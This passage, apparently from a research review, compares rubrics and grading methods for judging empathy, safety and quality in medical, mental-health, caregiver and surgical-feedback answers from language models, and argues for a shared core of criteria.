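Some low scores came from faults in the answers rather than a poor fit. A Japanese model, LLM-jp-3.1, averaged −0.062. When a user with sickle cell disease asked about painkillers, it named two drugs but omitted doses and the warning signs of an emergency, which would be a fault in any country.

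### Mental health, where empathy is part of the treatment

Empathy is part of how many forms of psychotherapy work, so *CounselBench*, by Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), scores it separately, rating emotional attunement, compassion or validation from 1 to 5. The rubric also covers overall quality, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity and unauthorised medical advice.

One hundred mental health professionals rated answers to 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply to anonymous users. Each question had answers from three models and a therapist, and five professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it.

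| Author of the answer | Empathy (1–5) | Overall quality (1–5) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.22 | 4.29 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.28 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.76 | 3.26 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.72 | 2.60 | 17% |

GPT-4 and Gemini scored almost the same on overall quality but differed by 0.6 points on empathy. In comments on their low-rated answers, Gemini's most common problem was a lack of empathy (44%) and GPT-4's was unconstructive feedback (49%), so a developer would need to fix different things in each. However, a general rubric with a separate empathy domain could have shown the same gap in empathy scores.

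The item on medical advice is the more specialised part. Raters flagged advice to take antidepressants, or even to try common therapy techniques, because both require an individual assessment. A general criterion that rewards "specific treatment advice" would suit HealthBench's clinician with the haemophilia patient, but not these users.

Raters agreed closely on empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 when averaged across questions, slightly higher than for any other quality reported. Empathy therefore need not be harder to rate than facts. But raters were asked to give written reasons for only four of the six ratings, and empathy was not one of them.

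Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MentalHospital*, went further in defining the levels of empathy. Their benchmark uses 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records to create simulated patients, whom a model or clinician interviews, diagnoses and treats. The empathy rubric explicitly separates empathy from politeness and reassurance:

- At level 1, a reply may contain stock phrases such as "That must be very difficult", but it doesn't respond accurately to what the patient feels.
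- At level 2, the reply correctly acknowledges an emotion the patient has stated.
- Higher levels require the reply to recognise finer differences between emotions, or feelings that the patient has only implied.

A grader starts at level 5 and moves down until the text supports the level. Under these rules, adding sympathetic phrases alone shouldn't raise the score.

A published example casts some doubt on how strictly the grader applies them. A simulated patient reported anxiety and strange sounds. One model called this frightening and exhausting, said it was sorry and told the patient they did not have to face it alone. It scored 4 for empathy, although most of the reply would suit many other patients. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering or came from outside, and scored 1. For interviewing professionalism, the sympathetic reply scored 1 and GPT-5.5's scored 4.

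Surprisingly, human experts averaged only 1.22 for empathy, while medical trainees averaged 1.63 and the highest-scoring model, MedGemma-4B, which did very badly at diagnosis, reached 2.16. Experts, however, scored higher than trainees for professionalism (4.25 against 3.86), as one would expect from a rubric that reflects clinical skill. The low empathy scores may mean that experts expressed little warmth, or that they saw no reason to comfort a simulated patient. Or the rubric may miss how experienced clinicians show understanding, for instance by asking the right question.

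A specially trained model produced these scores. Training raised its agreement with experts on empathy from a weighted kappa of 0.68 to 0.93, so a specialised rubric may need a specialised grader. The test included only answers to which three experts had given identical scores, and those are probably easier to grade. General-purpose graders did worse in other mental health studies. Li and colleagues found that these graders inflated scores and overlooked toxic passages. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) reports that they were reliable on guidance but less precise on empathy.

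### Risks in answers to caregivers

Family caregivers often ask for practical help and reveal distress in the same message. Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RubRIX*, designed a rubric for this situation, focusing on people who care for someone with dementia. They analysed models' answers to 152 questions, looked for recurring problems and worked with clinicians to turn these into 29 yes-or-no items under five headings:

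- inattention, such as ignoring signs of distress
- bias and stigma
- inaccurate information
- uncritical affirmation, such as endorsing a harmful way of coping
- epistemic arrogance, meaning unjustified certainty

Uncritical affirmation is especially relevant to empathy, because it lets a grader mark a warm reply down for agreeing with something harmful.

The researchers had six models answer more than 20,000 caregivers' posts. An automatic grader checked each answer, and the model then revised its answer using the grader's comments. After one revision, the share of items flagged fell by 25% to 98%, depending on the model and the set of posts. GPT-4o mini had one of the largest falls, but its original answers to dementia caregivers were flagged on only about 1.3 of the 29 items on average.

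The same rubric and grader guided the revisions and scored them, so a large improvement in score was likely. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of answers described a "modest yet consistent" improvement in empathetic tone. Some revisions fixed serious omissions. When a caregiver mentioned that their father had talked about killing himself, the first answer discussed catheters without addressing the threat, but the revised answer addressed it first. Another revision introduced an error by mentioning a "sunshine list" that may not exist.

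The grader seemed fairly reliable. Three of the paper's authors accepted its judgement for 133 of 150 answers. But they saw each judgement before deciding whether it was appropriate, which is an easier test for the grader to pass than having them score the answers independently and comparing the results.

### Criteria discovered from data

A committee writing a rubric can include only the qualities its members think of. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, instead used a language model to find criteria in 4,210 recorded pieces of spoken feedback that surgeons gave trainees during live operations.

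The researchers ran GPT-4o several times, each time giving it examples of the feedback and definitions of feedback and of the responses that would make it effective. Each run produced its own criteria. They applied these to the feedback, grouped criteria that produced similar scores and had GPT-4o merge each group into one. Six criteria remained: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection (whether the feedback prompts the trainee to think).

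Two people then used the criteria to score 30 remarks from 1 to 5. Agreement between them, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.44 for timeliness to 0.79 for encouragement. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people ranged from 0.54 to 0.79. With only 30 remarks, these estimates are imprecise.

Unlike the other studies, this one also tested whether the scores predicted what people did next. The team measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The six scores reached 0.75 for predicting whether the trainee changed what they were doing, compared with 0.70 for categories experts had defined earlier. The scores and categories together reached 0.78. The new criteria had an advantage because GPT-4o had information about which responses mattered when it proposed them.

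The best criteria depended on the outcome. Trainees changed their behaviour more often after feedback that scored highly for timeliness or actionability, and less often after encouraging or reflective feedback. But they were more likely to acknowledge reflective and clear feedback aloud. Encouragement may have been linked to less change because surgeons praise things that are already going well. Researchers using this method for chatbot answers would also have to choose an outcome, since the answers that reassure patients may not be the ones that get them to hospital.

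### The case for a common core

Specialised rubrics make studies harder to compare. Reviews already show that many teams write their own rubrics, and a hospital can't use two studies that define empathy differently to choose between chatbots. Writing rubrics also takes experts away from other work. At $29.50 each, rubrics for 5,000 conversations would cost about $147,500. A team can reuse them for every new version of a chatbot, but new questions need new rubrics.

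The differences between specialised rubrics may also matter less than their designers expect. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) applied the evaluation methods of three mental health benchmarks, including CounselBench, to the same answers. All three methods produced similar overall rankings. On empathy, the only quality all three assessed, nearly every grader ranked the four sources of CounselBench answers in the same order.

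Rankings shifted more across specificity, relevance and active listening, which are related qualities with different definitions. The model Mixtral came fifth, second and third on these, respectively. Sprigler and colleagues therefore recommend shared definitions.

Models did all the grading in this comparison, and their agreement with one another does not show that people would agree with them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made model graders more consistent with one another but not with humans. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced older grading models with newer ones, scores for the same answers fell, and empathy scores were among those that fell most.

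A common core with added criteria is a possible compromise, and several teams already use some version of it:

- *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark, combines shared criteria on matters such as safety and communication with criteria for individual cases. About 42% of its criteria appear in only one of its 2,500 cases. Simple cases have proportionally more shared criteria, and complex ones have more of their own.
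- Shah and colleagues required every rubric to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating information already in the record.
- Goel and colleagues adapted their dementia rubric for other caregivers by changing the references and examples, while keeping all five headings.

OMNI's assessors suggested something similar when they asked for "plug-in" domains, and Google's adaptive Boolean rubric selects relevant items from a longer list. A shared core allows comparisons between studies, and the additions can cover dangers specific to a particular use. But someone still has to notice that an addition is needed. A team that used only the core for questions about depression could miss unauthorised treatment advice.

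None of these studies tests whether a specialised rubric predicts patients' outcomes better than a general one. Goel and colleagues did not measure caregivers' wellbeing, and Shah and colleagues did not assess the care that followed. The surgical study comes closest, but its outcomes were the immediate reactions of trainees and their teachers.

Researchers could start by adapting the Oxford trial, in which people used chatbots to decide what to do about an invented illness. They could score a varied set of written answers with both kinds of rubric, give each answer to several readers, and check which score better predicted whether the readers chose the right action. A stronger test would follow real patients after they read the answers, to see whether they sought care in time and recovered.
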